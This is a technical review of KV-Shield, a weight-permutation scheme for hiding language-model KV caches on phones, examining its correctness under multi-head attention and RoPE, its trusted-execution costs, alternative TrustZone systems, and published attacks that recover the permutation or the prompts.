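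Permuting the weights doesn't change their size or the size of the cached vectors, so the cache needs no extra memory, ordinary attention code can process it, and the model doesn't need retraining. KV-Shield also adds no noise. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, models lost much of their accuracy when noise was added.

The results can still differ slightly from those of the ordinary model, because computers round after each addition and adding the same products in a different order can change the last digits. This is unlikely to matter, since Yuan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with STIP, which permutes more of the model than KV-Shield does. They tested models with 4 million to 70 billion parameters, using 10,000 samples each.

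Yang and colleagues gave the algebra for KV-Shield and measured how long its permutations take for a single layer. They did not run a complete model with the scheme, so they can't report the quality of its answers or its speed in use. They also did not test the scheme by attacking a permuted cache.

Their security analysis is one short paragraph. They state that the original keys and values are never in the untrusted side's memory, and that an attacker cannot recreate the conversation from the permuted ones. The algebra supports the claim about memory, but the only support for the claim about the attacker is the intuition behind the example above. That example concerns replaying the cache in an ordinary model and does not cover an attacker who compares individual vectors or tries to work out $R$.

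### Folding the reverse permutation into the output weights

The TEE does not need to take part in every step. After attention, the layer multiplies $a$ by $W_o$, and the TEE could apply the reverse permutation to this matrix when the model loads:

$$aW_o = (aR)(R^\top W_o)$$

The GPU would then multiply its permuted output $aR$ by $R^\top W_o$ and get the correct result directly. If one column of $W_o$ in the example is (1, 0, 2, 1), the ordinary model computes 1.08 + 2 × 2.00 + 3.08, which is about 8.15 when using the unrounded entries. The permuted column is (2, 1, 1, 0), so the GPU computes 2 × 2.00 + 1.08 + 3.08 and gets the same result.

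Yuan and colleagues used this method in STIP in 2023, the year before KV-Shield. In their setting, a developer wants to run a private model on someone else's cloud server, which neither the developer nor the user trusts. The developer permutes all the weights before uploading them, and the server runs the model with its usual software, including an ordinary KV cache. Luo and colleagues later built the same method into KV-Cloak, using mixing matrices instead of permutations.

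*Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also uses this identity, but outside privacy research, for low-power memory that sometimes flips bits. Swapping columns of the value weights together with the matching rows of the output weights leaves the model's results unchanged. The researchers use these swaps to gather the most error-sensitive weights in one place and protect only those.

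With folding, KV-Shield would make 32 fewer trips to the TEE per token on LLaMA-2-7B, one for each layer. The TEE could delete $R$ after loading, since no later step uses it. A saved cache would stay usable as long as the phone kept the same permuted weights.

Yang and colleagues do not discuss this option. They may have borrowed the TEE step from TransLinkGuard, a scheme they describe that protects a model's weights against theft. The step is useful there because someone who copies the permuted model cannot run it properly without the TEE. But KV-Shield is not meant to protect the weights, and the repeated trips seem to do little to help hide the cache.

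### What the GPU still handles in the clear

The trips to the TEE may even weaken the scheme. Once the TEE has restored $a$, it has to be multiplied by $W_o$. Yang and colleagues don't say where this happens, but for LLaMA-2-7B the matrix takes 64 MiB in 32-bit numbers, and the phone chips they list have 15 to 32 MiB of secure memory. This limit and the principle of using the GPU as much as possible both suggest that $a$ goes back to the GPU.

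The GPU then handles the same vector in both orders. In the example, it computes (2.00, 1.08, 3.08, 5.85) and gets back (1.08, 5.85, 2.00, 3.08). Anyone who sees both can match the entries and work out the secret order, except where two entries are equal. Yuan and colleagues had warned that one such pair of vectors is enough to recover a permutation, and KV-Shield would create a pair in every layer for every token. The malicious app would have to read both vectors from local memory. Whether it can depends on how the attention code uses that memory, and nobody has published a test of this.

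Folding removes the pair, because $a$ never appears in its normal order. It does put $R^\top W_o$ on the GPU, where an attacker with the public $W_o$ could compare the rows and find $R$. But the permuted query, key and value weights in KV-Shield as published already allow the same comparison, which is why Belikov and Fedotov reject KV-Shield for public models. Folding therefore gives an attacker more data for a known attack, while sending $a$ to the TEE makes a different attack possible.

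Neither version hides the layer's input $x$, which the GPU receives in the normal order. An attacker who reads $x$ can multiply it by the public weights to get the unpermuted key and value, or look up the token if $x$ is the first layer's input.

This input may well pass through local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf estimate that on their AMD card an attacker could steal about 2.5 MB each of inputs and weights per layer. For a single token, the input to a LLaMA-2-7B layer takes only 16 KiB in 32-bit numbers. That fits in the local memory of one compute unit on the card, so efficient code would probably keep it there.

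STIP also hides the layer inputs. The user's device looks up each token's embedding and applies another permutation, $\pi$, before sending it to the server. The developer permutes the weights to match, so the query weights, for example, become $\pi^\top W_q R$. The hidden states between layers stay permuted, and only the user's device can restore the final output to its normal order. On a phone, the TEE could in principle do the user's part, with one step at the start of each token and one at the end. But STIP requires the original weights to be secret from the server, while the attacker in KV-Shield's threat model can download them.

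## Does the permutation still give correct answers in current models?

Permuting the query and key weights as KV-Shield does would produce wrong answers in most current models. The proof covers neither multiple heads nor RoPE. The LLaMA and Qwen families, which Yang and colleagues name as examples, have both. Multiple heads rule out most permutations, and RoPE also rules out any reordering of query and key entries within a head.

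### Entries have to stay in their head

Reordering the terms of a dot product doesn't change the sum, but each attention head computes its own dot product and softmax. If the permutation moves an entry to another head, that entry's product is added to the wrong sum.

This happens in the earlier two-token example if the four entries form two heads of two entries each. In the normal order, the first head's scores for the two tokens are

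$$1\times2+4\times(-1)=-2, \qquad 1\times2+4\times0=2$$

After dividing by $\sqrt2$ and applying softmax, this head gives the first token 6% of the weight and the second 94%. In the secret order, the first head contains the old third and first entries, and its scores are

$$0\times3+1\times2=2, \qquad 0\times1+1\times2=2$$

Each token now gets half the weight. Adding the scores of both heads would still give the right totals, but the model never adds them.

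A valid permutation can reorder the entries within a head and move whole heads, as long as the query, key and value parts of each head move together. For two heads of four entries each, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a study of how to represent model weights, counts 1,152 orders that keep the heads intact, out of 40,320 possible orders. If the values within each head can be ordered separately from the queries and keys, the number of valid combinations rises to 663,552.

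Yang and colleagues use one random permutation of all the entries in a vector and don't mention this restriction. For LLaMA-2-7B, a permutation drawn at random from all possible ones would almost certainly mix entries from different heads. The TEE can easily fix this by drawing a separate permutation for each head.

### Shared key heads and biases

KV-Shield's equations don't have matching dimensions under grouped-query attention. They multiply the query, key and value weight matrices by the same square permutation matrix. In Qwen2-7B, a query has 3,584 entries but a key or value has 512, so a permutation of 3,584 entries cannot be applied to the key weights. Yang and colleagues list the smaller key and value sizes in their table of cache sizes but don't account for them in their proof.

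The TEE can fix this too, by drawing a permutation of 128 entries for each of the four key heads and using it for the seven query heads that share that key head. To move a key head, it would also have to move the corresponding value head and all seven query heads. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a scheme that shuffles heads in this way. The scheme also shuffles the query heads within each group, but that doesn't change the order of anything in the cache.

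Qwen2 also has query, key and value biases to permute. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that without RoPE, a key bias has no effect on attention, because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and softmax ignores such a shift. Forgetting to permute the key bias would therefore be harmless in a model without RoPE, but it would matter with RoPE, which rotates the bias by a different angle at each position. Forgetting to permute the query bias causes errors in either case.

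### Why RoPE breaks the proof

*CommVQ* (2025), a paper on cache compression, lists LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen among the open models that use RoPE. These models divide the entries of each query and key head into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. At position $m$, the pair $(a, b)$ becomes

$$(a\cos m\theta - b\sin m\theta,\;\; a\sin m\theta + b\cos m\theta)$$

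Each pair has its own frequency $\theta$. In a head of 128 entries, the original formula gives 64 frequencies, from 1 radian (about 57°) per token down to about 0.0001 radians. Because the model rotates both queries and keys, their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on where they are in the text.

Let $R_m$ be the rotation of a whole head at position $m$, and let $P$ be the secret permutation, written as $R$ in the previous section. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the ordinary score, before scaling, is

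$$(qR_m)(kR_n)^\top = q\,R_{m-n}\,k^\top$$

KV-Shield permutes the weights, so the permutation comes before the rotation:

$$(qPR_m)(kPR_n)^\top = q\,P R_{m-n} P^\top k^\top$$

$P$ and $P^\top$ no longer cancel, because the rotation is between them. The scores are correct for all queries and keys only if

$$P R_t P^\top = R_t \quad \text{for every distance } t$$

*MeRoTune* (2026), a paper on merging models, derives the same condition for a broader class of matrices. It warns that a matrix violating this condition silently distorts how the model treats distance.

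Luo and colleagues state that KV-Shield is incompatible with RoPE because shuffling disrupts relative positions. They did not run KV-Shield to measure the damage. Their appendix derives which matrices are compatible with RoPE, because KV-Cloak needs such matrices, but it doesn't discuss permutations separately. For a permutation within one head, the condition leads to three restrictions:

1. $P$ cannot separate the two entries of a pair, because RoPE would then mix each of them with the wrong partner.
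2. $P$ cannot move a pair to another pair's place, because it would then rotate at the other pair's frequency. The frequencies are all different and none exceeds 1 radian, so the angles are already wrong for neighbouring tokens.
3. $P$ cannot swap the two entries of a pair, because that reverses the rotation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&\sin\varphi\\-\sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\\sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}$$

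Only the identity permutation is left, which moves nothing. The same argument applies to some implementations that pair each entry with the one half the head dimension away instead of with its neighbour.

### A wrong answer from one swap

Suppose a head has a single pair, which turns by 90° per token. The query is (2, 1), and the key of the previous token is (3, 1). Turning the query by 90° relative to the key gives (−1, 2), so the correct score is

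$$(-1)\times3+2\times1=-1$$

If $P$ swaps the two entries, the query becomes (1, 2) and the key (1, 3). Turning the query now gives (−2, 1), and the score is

$$(-2)\times1+1\times3=1$$

The swap makes the model treat the previous token as if it were the next one. If the current token's own key is (0, 1), its score is 1 with or without the swap, because at distance zero there is no relative rotation. The previous token should get 20% of the weight, but with the swap it gets 50%. At the original formula's fastest frequency, 1 radian per token, the swap would change the previous token's score from 2.94 to 4.62.

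Drawing a different permutation doesn't help. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* which weight changes leave the output of multi-head attention with RoPE exactly the same. Apart from swapping whole heads, the query and key weights can only be rotated and rescaled within each pair of dimensions. The proof requires conditions that almost all weights meet, such as no two heads being the same. The values, which RoPE doesn't rotate, can still undergo any invertible transformation within a head.

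The table shows how many orders of the cached keys remain possible in one layer.

| Model | Any order of the entries | Heads kept intact, ignoring RoPE | Valid with RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4,096! ≈ 3.6 × 10¹³⁰¹⁹ | 32! × (128!)³² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁶⁹³⁴ | 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ |
| Qwen2-7B | 512! ≈ 3.5 × 10¹¹⁶⁶ | 4! × (128!)⁴ ≈ 5.3 × 10⁸⁶³ | 4! = 24 |

The last column counts only permutations of whole heads, which are valid because all heads use the same frequencies. Even 32! possible orders give little protection, because an attacker doesn't have to try them all. For a candidate token, the attacker can compute all 32 key heads and compare each with the 32 stolen ones, which takes 1,024 comparisons, or 16 for Qwen2-7B.

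Quarter turns are also allowed. Turning $(a, b)$ by 90° gives $(-b, a)$, which swaps the entries and changes one sign. With four possible quarter turns for each of 64 pairs, a head has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations. But an attacker can ignore the signs and the order within each pair and compare only the sizes of the numbers. KV-Cloak rotates pairs by arbitrary angles, which changes those sizes.

KV-Shield's algebra does work for older models such as GPT-2 and BERT, provided that the permutation keeps each entry within its attention head. These models add position information to the input before attention, so nothing comes between $P$ and $P^\top$. Yang and colleagues include the vector size of both models in their timing tests. They appear not to have published a reply about RoPE, a revised version of the paper, or any code.

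### Reordering the frequencies too

One repair is to change RoPE to match the permutation, so that when a pair moves, its frequency moves with it. Trukhanov and Soloveychik (2024), in *Accurate Block Quantization in LLMs with Outliers*, used this method to compress the cache. They sort the entries of each key head so that those of similar size are stored together, and put the query entries in the same order. To keep RoPE correct, they also reorder the lists of frequencies, partners and signs in the rotation formula. With all three lists reordered, any order within a head works, including one that separates pairs. They prepare everything before the model runs, and they tested the method on Llama-2-7B.

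This corrects the answers but reveals the order. The GPU needs the lists to rotate queries and keys. The original frequencies are public and all different, so the new frequency list shows where each pair moved. For example, if its first frequency is the old seventeenth, the seventeenth pair is now first. The partner and sign lists reveal the rest of the order. The malicious app could read the lists only if they pass through local memory.

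The cached keys may reveal the order even without the lists. When a token occurs several times in a text, its first-layer keys differ only by their rotation. An attacker could look for two entries whose squares add up to the same number in all of these keys, then work out the pair's rotation frequency from how the entries change between positions.

The lists also complicate the software. *A3* (2025), a method for shrinking attention layers, needs a similar list of frequencies because it deletes some pairs. The list is small, but the paper notes that fast inference would need a custom GPU routine to look up the frequencies and rotate the entries in one step. Requiring such a routine goes against Yang and colleagues' aim of deploying models without modification.

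If small errors are acceptable, a scheme could leave RoPE unchanged and swap only pairs with similar frequencies. Under the original RoPE formula, the angles of the two slowest pairs in a 128-entry head drift apart by only about one degree over 1,000 tokens, while those of the two fastest drift apart by almost eight degrees per token. The covariant obfuscation scheme shuffles blocks within a head only inside windows of limited size, presumably for this reason. However, this keeps entries close to their original positions, which makes the order easier to guess.

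### Permuting only the values

A simpler fix is to permute only the values, not the queries or keys. RoPE does not act on values, so any order within a head gives correct results, and the developer can fold the reverse permutation into the output weights. Trukhanov and Soloveychik note that permuting values is much easier to implement than permuting keys.

Permuting only the values would probably stop the replay attack that KV-Shield was designed to prevent, because an ordinary copy of the model would attend to the right tokens in the stolen cache but get scrambled values from them. However, the keys would remain readable, and Luo and colleagues' enhanced collision attack recovers nearly the whole prompt from the keys of a single layer. The permutation would therefore do little against an attacker who has the model's weights.

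### Permuting after the rotation

The remaining option is to permute queries and keys after RoPE. The score is then

$$(qR_mP)(kR_nP)^\top = qR_mPP^\top R_n^\top k^\top = q\,R_{m-n}\,k^\top$$

This is correct for any permutation within a head. But $P$ can no longer be part of the weights, so something has to apply it to every new query and key while the model runs. If the GPU does this, its memory must hold both the original key and $P$, so the permutation no longer protects the cache.

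The TEE could do the rotation instead. The GPU would compute $qP$ and $kP$ from permuted weights, as in KV-Shield, and send both to the TEE. The TEE would restore the normal order, rotate the vectors, permute them again and return them. The GPU would never have the keys in their normal order, but an attacker who saw a key before and after the rotation could look for pairs of entries that had turned by a known angle. Using a different permutation after the rotation would make this harder.

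For LLaMA-2-7B, this adds a round trip to the TEE in each of the 32 layers for every token, with 8,192 numbers going each way. The trip has to happen before attention, so folding the reverse permutation into the output weights would not avoid it. *KVQuant* (2024), another paper on cache compression, describes storing unrotated keys in the cache and rotating them when they are used. That would be worse here, because the TEE would have to process every earlier key again for each new token. After 1,000 tokens, it would process 1,000 keys per layer instead of one.

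## What does the trusted execution environment do, and what does it cost?

KV-Shield relies on the trusted execution environment to permute the weights and to reverse the permutation after attention. In Yang and colleagues' tests, these steps were so slow that a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than two minutes per token. Most of that delay is probably avoidable, since two later systems have run entire language models, including the cache, inside TrustZone and lost only a few percent of their generation speed.

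### What fits in the secure memory

The permutation for LLaMA-2-7B takes up only 256 KiB, even with a separate list of positions for each layer. To undo the permutation on a result, the TEE needs another 32 KiB to hold one vector of 4,096 32-bit numbers and its reordered copy.

The TEE can shuffle a weight matrix without loading all of it at once. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 64 MiB, but reordering the columns only moves entries within each row, so the TEE can read one 16 KiB row, reorder it, write it out and go on to the next. Yang and colleagues did something similar, working through the weights in blocks.

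The key-value cache is too large for the secure memory on any of the four devices Yang and colleagues list. Rockchip's RK3399 chip has 32 MiB, MediaTek's MT8173 has 30 MiB, the HiKey 960 development board has 16 MiB and the Raspberry Pi 3 has 15 MiB. Even if the cache filled all 32 MiB, it would hold only 32 tokens for LLaMA-2-7B or 292 for Qwen2-7B.

OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone's secure world, sets aside 32 MB of memory by default, but *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone* (2019) reports that one application could not allocate more than 3 MB. KV-Shield's lists and vectors would still fit within 3 MB.

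The limits come at least partly from software. *WaTZ* (2022), a system for running WebAssembly programs in TrustZone, raised OP-TEE's limit to 27 MB. Above that, OP-TEE malfunctioned, probably because of how it tracks memory rather than because of the Arm hardware. Manufacturers also usually fix the size of the secure memory at startup and choose it for small tasks such as managing keys.

The other obstacle was speed, because without a GPU the secure world would have to compute attention on the CPU. Yang and colleagues also tried homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, but found it far too slow.

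### Forty-five minutes to start

Yang and colleagues timed the permutations in a TEE with 16 MB of memory, emulated with QEMU on an Intel 11800H processor. They wrote the permutation as simple loops. The table shows their times for one layer, and those times multiplied by the number of layers in a model of the same width.

| Vector width | Permute weights, one layer | Reverse one result, one layer | Model of this width | Start-up, all layers | Delay per token |
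|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 15.75 s | 0.9 s | GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | 3 minutes | 11 s |
| 3,584 | 71.44 s | 3.7 s | Qwen2-7B, 28 layers | 33 minutes | 104 s |
| 4,096 | 84.22 s | 4.3 s | LLaMA-2-7B, 32 layers | 45 minutes | 138 s |

The start-up time for Qwen2-7B is probably an overestimate, because the model's key and value matrices are narrower than the square matrices KV-Shield assumes. At 138 seconds per token, LLaMA-2-7B would take about 19 hours to produce a 500-token answer. The prompt would add to this, because each of its tokens also has an attention result in every layer. A 1,000-token prompt would take another 38 hours, unless the TEE handled many tokens at once.

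Yang and colleagues give a much lower start-up estimate, writing that a model with over 20 layers could take 5 minutes, which they call unacceptable for users. Twenty layers at 15.75 seconds each take just over 5 minutes, but 15.75 seconds is the time per layer at width 768, and the 7-billion-parameter models they discuss are about five times as wide. They also consider the delay per token too high for real-time use, and leave optimisation to future work.

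### A lookup instead of a multiplication

If a program multiplies by the full matrix $R$, of width $d$, reversing one attention result takes $d^2$ multiplications (16.8 million at width 4,096), and permuting a weight matrix takes $d^3$ (about 69 billion).

Reordering by a list of positions requires copying only 4,096 values for one result and 16.8 million for a weight matrix. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse step as "a memory copy with no arithmetic".

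Yang and colleagues' times for the weights match neither multiplying by $R$ nor copying entries. Increasing the width 5.3-fold, from 768 to 4,096, should make multiplication take about 150 times as long and copying 28 times as long. The measured time rose only 5.3-fold, staying at roughly 20 milliseconds per unit of width. The time for reversing a result also grew roughly in proportion to the width, as expected for copying, but each entry took about a millisecond.

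That pattern suggests a fixed delay for each row or entry. The program may have entered the TEE anew each time. *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone* reports that running an empty function in a Raspberry Pi's TEE took 1.31 milliseconds, close to the time per entry here. But this is a guess, because Yang and colleagues do not break down their times. Emulation alone explains little of the delay, since memory access in the Raspberry Pi study took only about twice as long under QEMU.

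Zhou and colleagues measured much shorter times using Occlum, a system for running ordinary programs in Intel's SGX, another kind of TEE. For a layer of width 768, they permuted a weight matrix in 3.96 milliseconds and restored the order of the results for 768 tokens in 4.12 milliseconds. Both operations took about 7 nanoseconds per entry, more than 100,000 times faster than in the KV-Shield test. A phone might well be slower than their machine, but at their rate, shuffling all of LLaMA-2-7B's query, key and value weights would take about 11 seconds, and reversing the 32 results for one token would take less than a millisecond.

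### The cost of entering and leaving the TEE

A faster permutation doesn't remove the delay of reaching the TEE. In every layer, the phone has to wait for the GPU to finish computing attention, then enter the secure world, reorder the result, return to the normal world and start the GPU again.

Measurements of the switch vary widely. *WaTZ* reports 86 microseconds to call a function in the secure world and 20 to return, on a board with an NXP i.MX 8M chip. On a Raspberry Pi 3B, *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone* reports 110 and 47 microseconds. *ReZone* (2022), a study of how to limit the privileges of TrustZone's operating system, measured only the time the processor takes to switch to that system's first instruction. This was 5.7 microseconds on an i.MX 8 board, so software probably accounts for most of the longer times.

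Waiting for the GPU may take longer than the switch. An ordinary program can give the GPU a long queue of tasks, but KV-Shield has to stop after attention in every layer. *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2025) reports a delay of about 400 microseconds per stop on a mobile GPU.

A LLaMA-2-7B attention result takes 16 KiB in 32-bit numbers, so sending it to the TEE and back in all 32 layers moves only 1 MiB per token. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) explains that a phone's CPU, GPU and NPU share the same main memory, so the data need not cross a slow external link. Current GPU software may still copy the data from one part of that memory to another, but even at a modest 2 GB per second, copying 1 MiB takes about half a millisecond.

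These figures give a rough estimate for a careful implementation on LLaMA-2-7B:

| Step | Per layer | Per token, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the GPU | 400 µs | 12.8 ms |
| Enter and leave the TEE | 106–157 µs | 3.4–5.0 ms |
| Reorder 4,096 entries | 29 µs | 0.9 ms |
| Copy 32 KiB | 16 µs | 0.5 ms |
| Total | about 0.6 ms | about 18–19 ms |

The numbers come from different devices, so the total could easily be off by a factor of two or more. The total is still about 7,000 times less than 138 seconds. On a phone that normally produces ten tokens per second, each token would take about 118 milliseconds instead of 100.

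Better software could reduce the delay further. *Accelerating Mobile Inference through Fine-Grained CPU-GPU Co-Execution* (2025) describes a way to synchronise the CPU and GPU through shared memory with less overhead. Folding the reverse permutation into the output weights would eliminate the visits to the TEE. But making the scheme work with RoPE by rotating the queries and keys inside the TEE would add a second visit per layer and roughly double the delay.

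A long prompt doesn't need a separate call to the TEE for each token, because the TEE can reorder the results of many tokens at once. *ReZone* shows how much this batching can help. Its extra protection made each switch about 13 times as slow, and an encryption test with 3,884 calls to the secure world took 3.65 times as long as without the protection. Cutting the number of calls to 96 reduced that to 1.09 times. For a 1,000-token prompt, LLaMA-2-7B's results take up about 16 MB per layer, which is more than the 9 MB buffer that *WaTZ* could share between the two worlds, so KV-Shield might need a few calls per layer.

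A less careful implementation could be far slower. Zhou and colleagues built a prototype that combines permutation with other ways of disguising weights. It took 856 milliseconds to run one block of BERT-Base. The GPU computed for about 5 of those milliseconds, transfers between the TEE and the GPU took 321, and recovering the correct results took 467. The prototype sends data through sockets, a general way for programs to exchange messages. It also disguises every large matrix multiplication in the block, so its TEE has much more to do than KV-Shield's.

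### Is a TEE necessary for the permutation?

An ordinary CPU program could probably replace the trusted execution environment against the attacker that Yang and colleagues assume. The operating system normally stops the malicious app from reading another program's main memory, so the language model's own process could store the permutation and undo it in the results. The process would still have to wait for the GPU, but it would avoid the switches to the secure world.

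A TEE can keep the permutation secret from an attacker who has taken over the operating system. But that attacker could probably also read the unpermuted layer inputs in the GPU's main memory, which reveal the original keys and values, so the conversation would still be exposed.

### Running the whole model in TrustZone

TrustZone can now run language models, so Yang and colleagues' view that it is too limited is out of date. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) run models with up to 8 billion parameters in TrustZone on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with 16 GB of memory and a neural processing unit (NPU), which speeds up neural networks. The weights, the cache and the intermediate results stay in secure memory. TZ-LLM is designed to prevent theft of the model, but the same isolation hides the cache, even from an attacker who controls the normal operating system.

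TZ-LLM borrows memory from the normal system when it needs it. TrustZone can protect only eight regions on this board, and each must be one continuous stretch of physical memory. Linux must therefore first move other programs' data out of the way, which can take 4.2 seconds for Llama-3-8B's 8 GB of weights. Reading the weights from storage takes another 4.1 seconds, and decrypting them takes 0.9 seconds. TZ-LLM hides much of this delay by preparing the next weights while the model computes with the current ones. The cache is in a second region, which grows as the model generates tokens.

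The other problem was sharing the NPU between the normal and secure worlds. Its normal driver has an estimated 60,000 lines of code, including the parts of Linux it depends on, which is a lot of code to trust with secrets. Restarting the driver at every switch between worlds would take 32 milliseconds each time. TZ-LLM leaves scheduling and power management to this driver, but adds a second one of about 1,000 lines in the secure world. When a secure task's turn comes, the small driver blocks the normal system's access to the NPU and waits for any running task to finish before letting the NPU read secure memory.

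Wang and colleagues found that TZ-LLM generated tokens 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly than the same models without protection. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, the first token took 5.2 to 28.3% longer than on an unprotected system that also loads its weights from storage for every prompt. Compared with a system that keeps its weights in memory, the first-token overhead was as high as 8.5 times, but it was 13.0 to 18.9% for 512-token prompts.

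Their results also show that the secure world needs an accelerator mainly for processing prompts. With only the CPU, Llama-3-8B took 165 seconds to process a 512-token prompt, and the NPU made this step 12.5 times faster. Generating tokens was only 1.3 times faster with the NPU, because the model processes one token at a time and cannot use the NPU's full capacity.

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the processor's support for virtual machines to hide individual pages of memory from the normal operating system, so it doesn't have to search for a continuous region. It allocated 8 GB in 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for a continuous region. Switching the NPU to protected mode took 0.21 milliseconds, and models generated tokens 0.57 to 6.29% more slowly than without protection.

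FlexServe also protects caches that it keeps for later conversations. When other apps need the memory, FlexServe encrypts the cache, writes it to storage and erases the original pages. This lets the phone reclaim memory that a fixed secure region would keep reserved. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, permanently reserving 8 GB for the secure world reduced a database's throughput by 43%.

Both teams used development boards, so the overhead on a commercial phone may differ. Neither system can completely hide a conversation that the user types into an ordinary app, because a compromised operating system can read the text there. A leak like LeftoverLocals would also be possible if the NPU kept data in its internal memory after a secure task.

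Even so, TZ-LLM and FlexServe hide more than KV-Shield does, including the layer inputs, and their overhead per token is lower than the estimated overhead of KV-Shield's calls into the TEE. They also work with RoPE, because they run the model's ordinary computations. KV-Shield's remaining advantage is that it needs only a small trusted program and less than 1 MiB of secure memory. The other two need gigabytes of memory and changes to the device's system software, which usually only the manufacturer can make.

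## Can an attacker undo a fixed permutation?

An attacker who has the model's original weights can undo KV-Shield's permutation with very little data, such as a few rows of a shuffled weight matrix or the cached vector of one known word. Even without finding the permutation, the attacker can recognise tokens by sorting the entries of their cached vectors. Repairing KV-Shield to work with several heads or with RoPE does not stop most of these attacks.

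### Comparing the shuffled weights with the originals

KV-Shield keeps the permutation $R$ in the TEE but gives the GPU the product $WR$. Belikov and Fedotov object that an attacker who knows $W$ and sees $WR$ can work out $R$. This takes no real calculation, because $R$ only reorders the columns of $W$. Suppose that

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}5&1&8\\2&7&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad WR=\begin{pmatrix}8&5&1\\3&2&7\end{pmatrix}$$

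Columns 1, 2 and 3 of $WR$ match columns 3, 1 and 2 of $W$, so the secret order is 3, 1, 2. With 4,096 columns, a program can find the order with a lookup table.

The attacker can match columns using only a few entries from each. If the weights in a row follow a bell curve and the model stores them as 16-bit numbers (in the bfloat16 format), about one pair in a thousand is equal. One row of $WR$ would then leave several thousand ambiguous pairs among 4,096 columns, two rows would leave a handful, and three would leave practically none. Three rows take up 24 KiB and can come from the query, key or value weights, since KV-Shield uses the same $R$ for all three.

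Once the attacker has $R$, the cache is no better protected than an ordinary one. Belikov and Fedotov did not run this attack, but there is little doubt it would work as long as the attacker can read the weights, because $WR$ contains the same numbers as $W$ and the attacker can match them exactly.

### Using text the attacker already knows

If the attacker cannot read the weights, one known token and its cached vector may be enough to recover the permutation. In the earlier two-token example, the first token's value is (4, 0, 2, 6), and the cache holds (2, 4, 6, 0). The 2 was in third place, the 4 in first, the 6 in fourth and the 0 in second, so the order is 3, 1, 4, 2. The attacker can now restore the second token's cached value from (2, 0, 2, 8) to (0, 8, 2, 2).

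This works only if the known vector's entries are all different. The second token's value contains two 2s, so it would have left two possible orders. In a real model, two entries may also be so close that rounding swaps them. The attacker can fix both problems by matching each position across several known tokens at once. Entries must also stay within their attention heads, so the attacker can solve each head of 128 entries separately, which makes the attack easier.

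Known text is easy to find. Every conversation with a chat model starts with the same special tokens, and many apps add fixed instructions before the user's first message. An attacker could also send the victim an email that the phone's assistant will summarise. A cached vector depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so anyone with the public weights can compute the vectors for a known opening in every layer. Using a separate permutation for each layer would therefore not help much.

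KV-Shield draws $R$ when the model loads and keeps it until the model reloads. An attacker who recovers $R$ once can therefore read everything in the cache, including text from before the attack, and everything the user types before the reload. Standard encryption is designed to keep its key secret even if the attacker has large amounts of text in both original and encrypted form.

### Recognising a shuffled vector

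An attacker with only the cache and the public weights can use properties that a permutation doesn't change. If $s(\cdot)$ sorts the entries of a vector, then

$$s(kR)=s(k), \qquad \lVert kR\rVert=\lVert k\rVert, \qquad (kR)(k'R)^\top=k\,k'^\top$$

The keys in the two-token example are (2, −1, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 1, −1). The cache stores them as (3, 2, 0, −1) and (1, 2, −1, 0). The permutation doesn't change the first key's sorted values (−1, 0, 2, 3), its squared length of 14, or its dot product of 7 with the second key. KV-Shield must preserve dot products between queries and keys because attention uses them to compute its scores.

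To test a candidate token, the attacker computes its key with the public weights, sorts it, and compares it with the sorted stolen key. The candidate key (2, −1, 3, 0) sorts to (−1, 0, 2, 3), which matches the first stolen key exactly after sorting. The candidate key (1, 3, −2, 0) sorts to (−2, 0, 1, 3), which differs from the sorted stolen key by 1 in two places, for a total distance of 2. If the permutation keeps heads intact, the attacker sorts each head separately, which preserves more information.

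The first layer is the easiest target in most current models. The attacker can sort the numbers within each entry of the dictionary of value vectors that Yi and colleagues describe, then sort each stolen value vector the same way and look it up without knowing the surrounding tokens. Identifying one of 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, and a sorted list of 128 numbers should contain far more.

Once the attacker recognises one token, that token also becomes known text. The attacker can compare its unsorted vector with the cached one to recover most or all of $R$, and then no longer needs to sort anything.

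### Recovering prompts from shuffled hidden states

The best evidence that sorting works comes from hidden states rather than KV caches. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered nearly all their test prompts from hidden states whose entries they had shuffled. Their method works like the collision attack, except that the attacker first sorts the entries of the stolen hidden state and of each candidate's hidden state. The attacker then sums the absolute differences between the sorted entries and accepts the first candidate whose sum is below a threshold or, if none passes, the one with the smallest sum.

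Thomas and colleagues tuned the threshold for each layer on 50 prompts. Testing the most likely tokens first reduced the average number of trials per token to about 100, from half the vocabulary (128,000 tokens for one of their models). They also saved the keys and values of the text recovered so far and reused them for every candidate, which made the attack about 20 times faster. In *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, Pal, Choi and colleagues, from the same team, report that recovering a 50-token prompt typically takes less than two minutes.

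The team attacked Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 1,000 web texts from after the models' training cutoffs, each cut to at most 50 tokens. In the hardest test, they shuffled each hidden state's entries in a different order, then shuffled the tokens.

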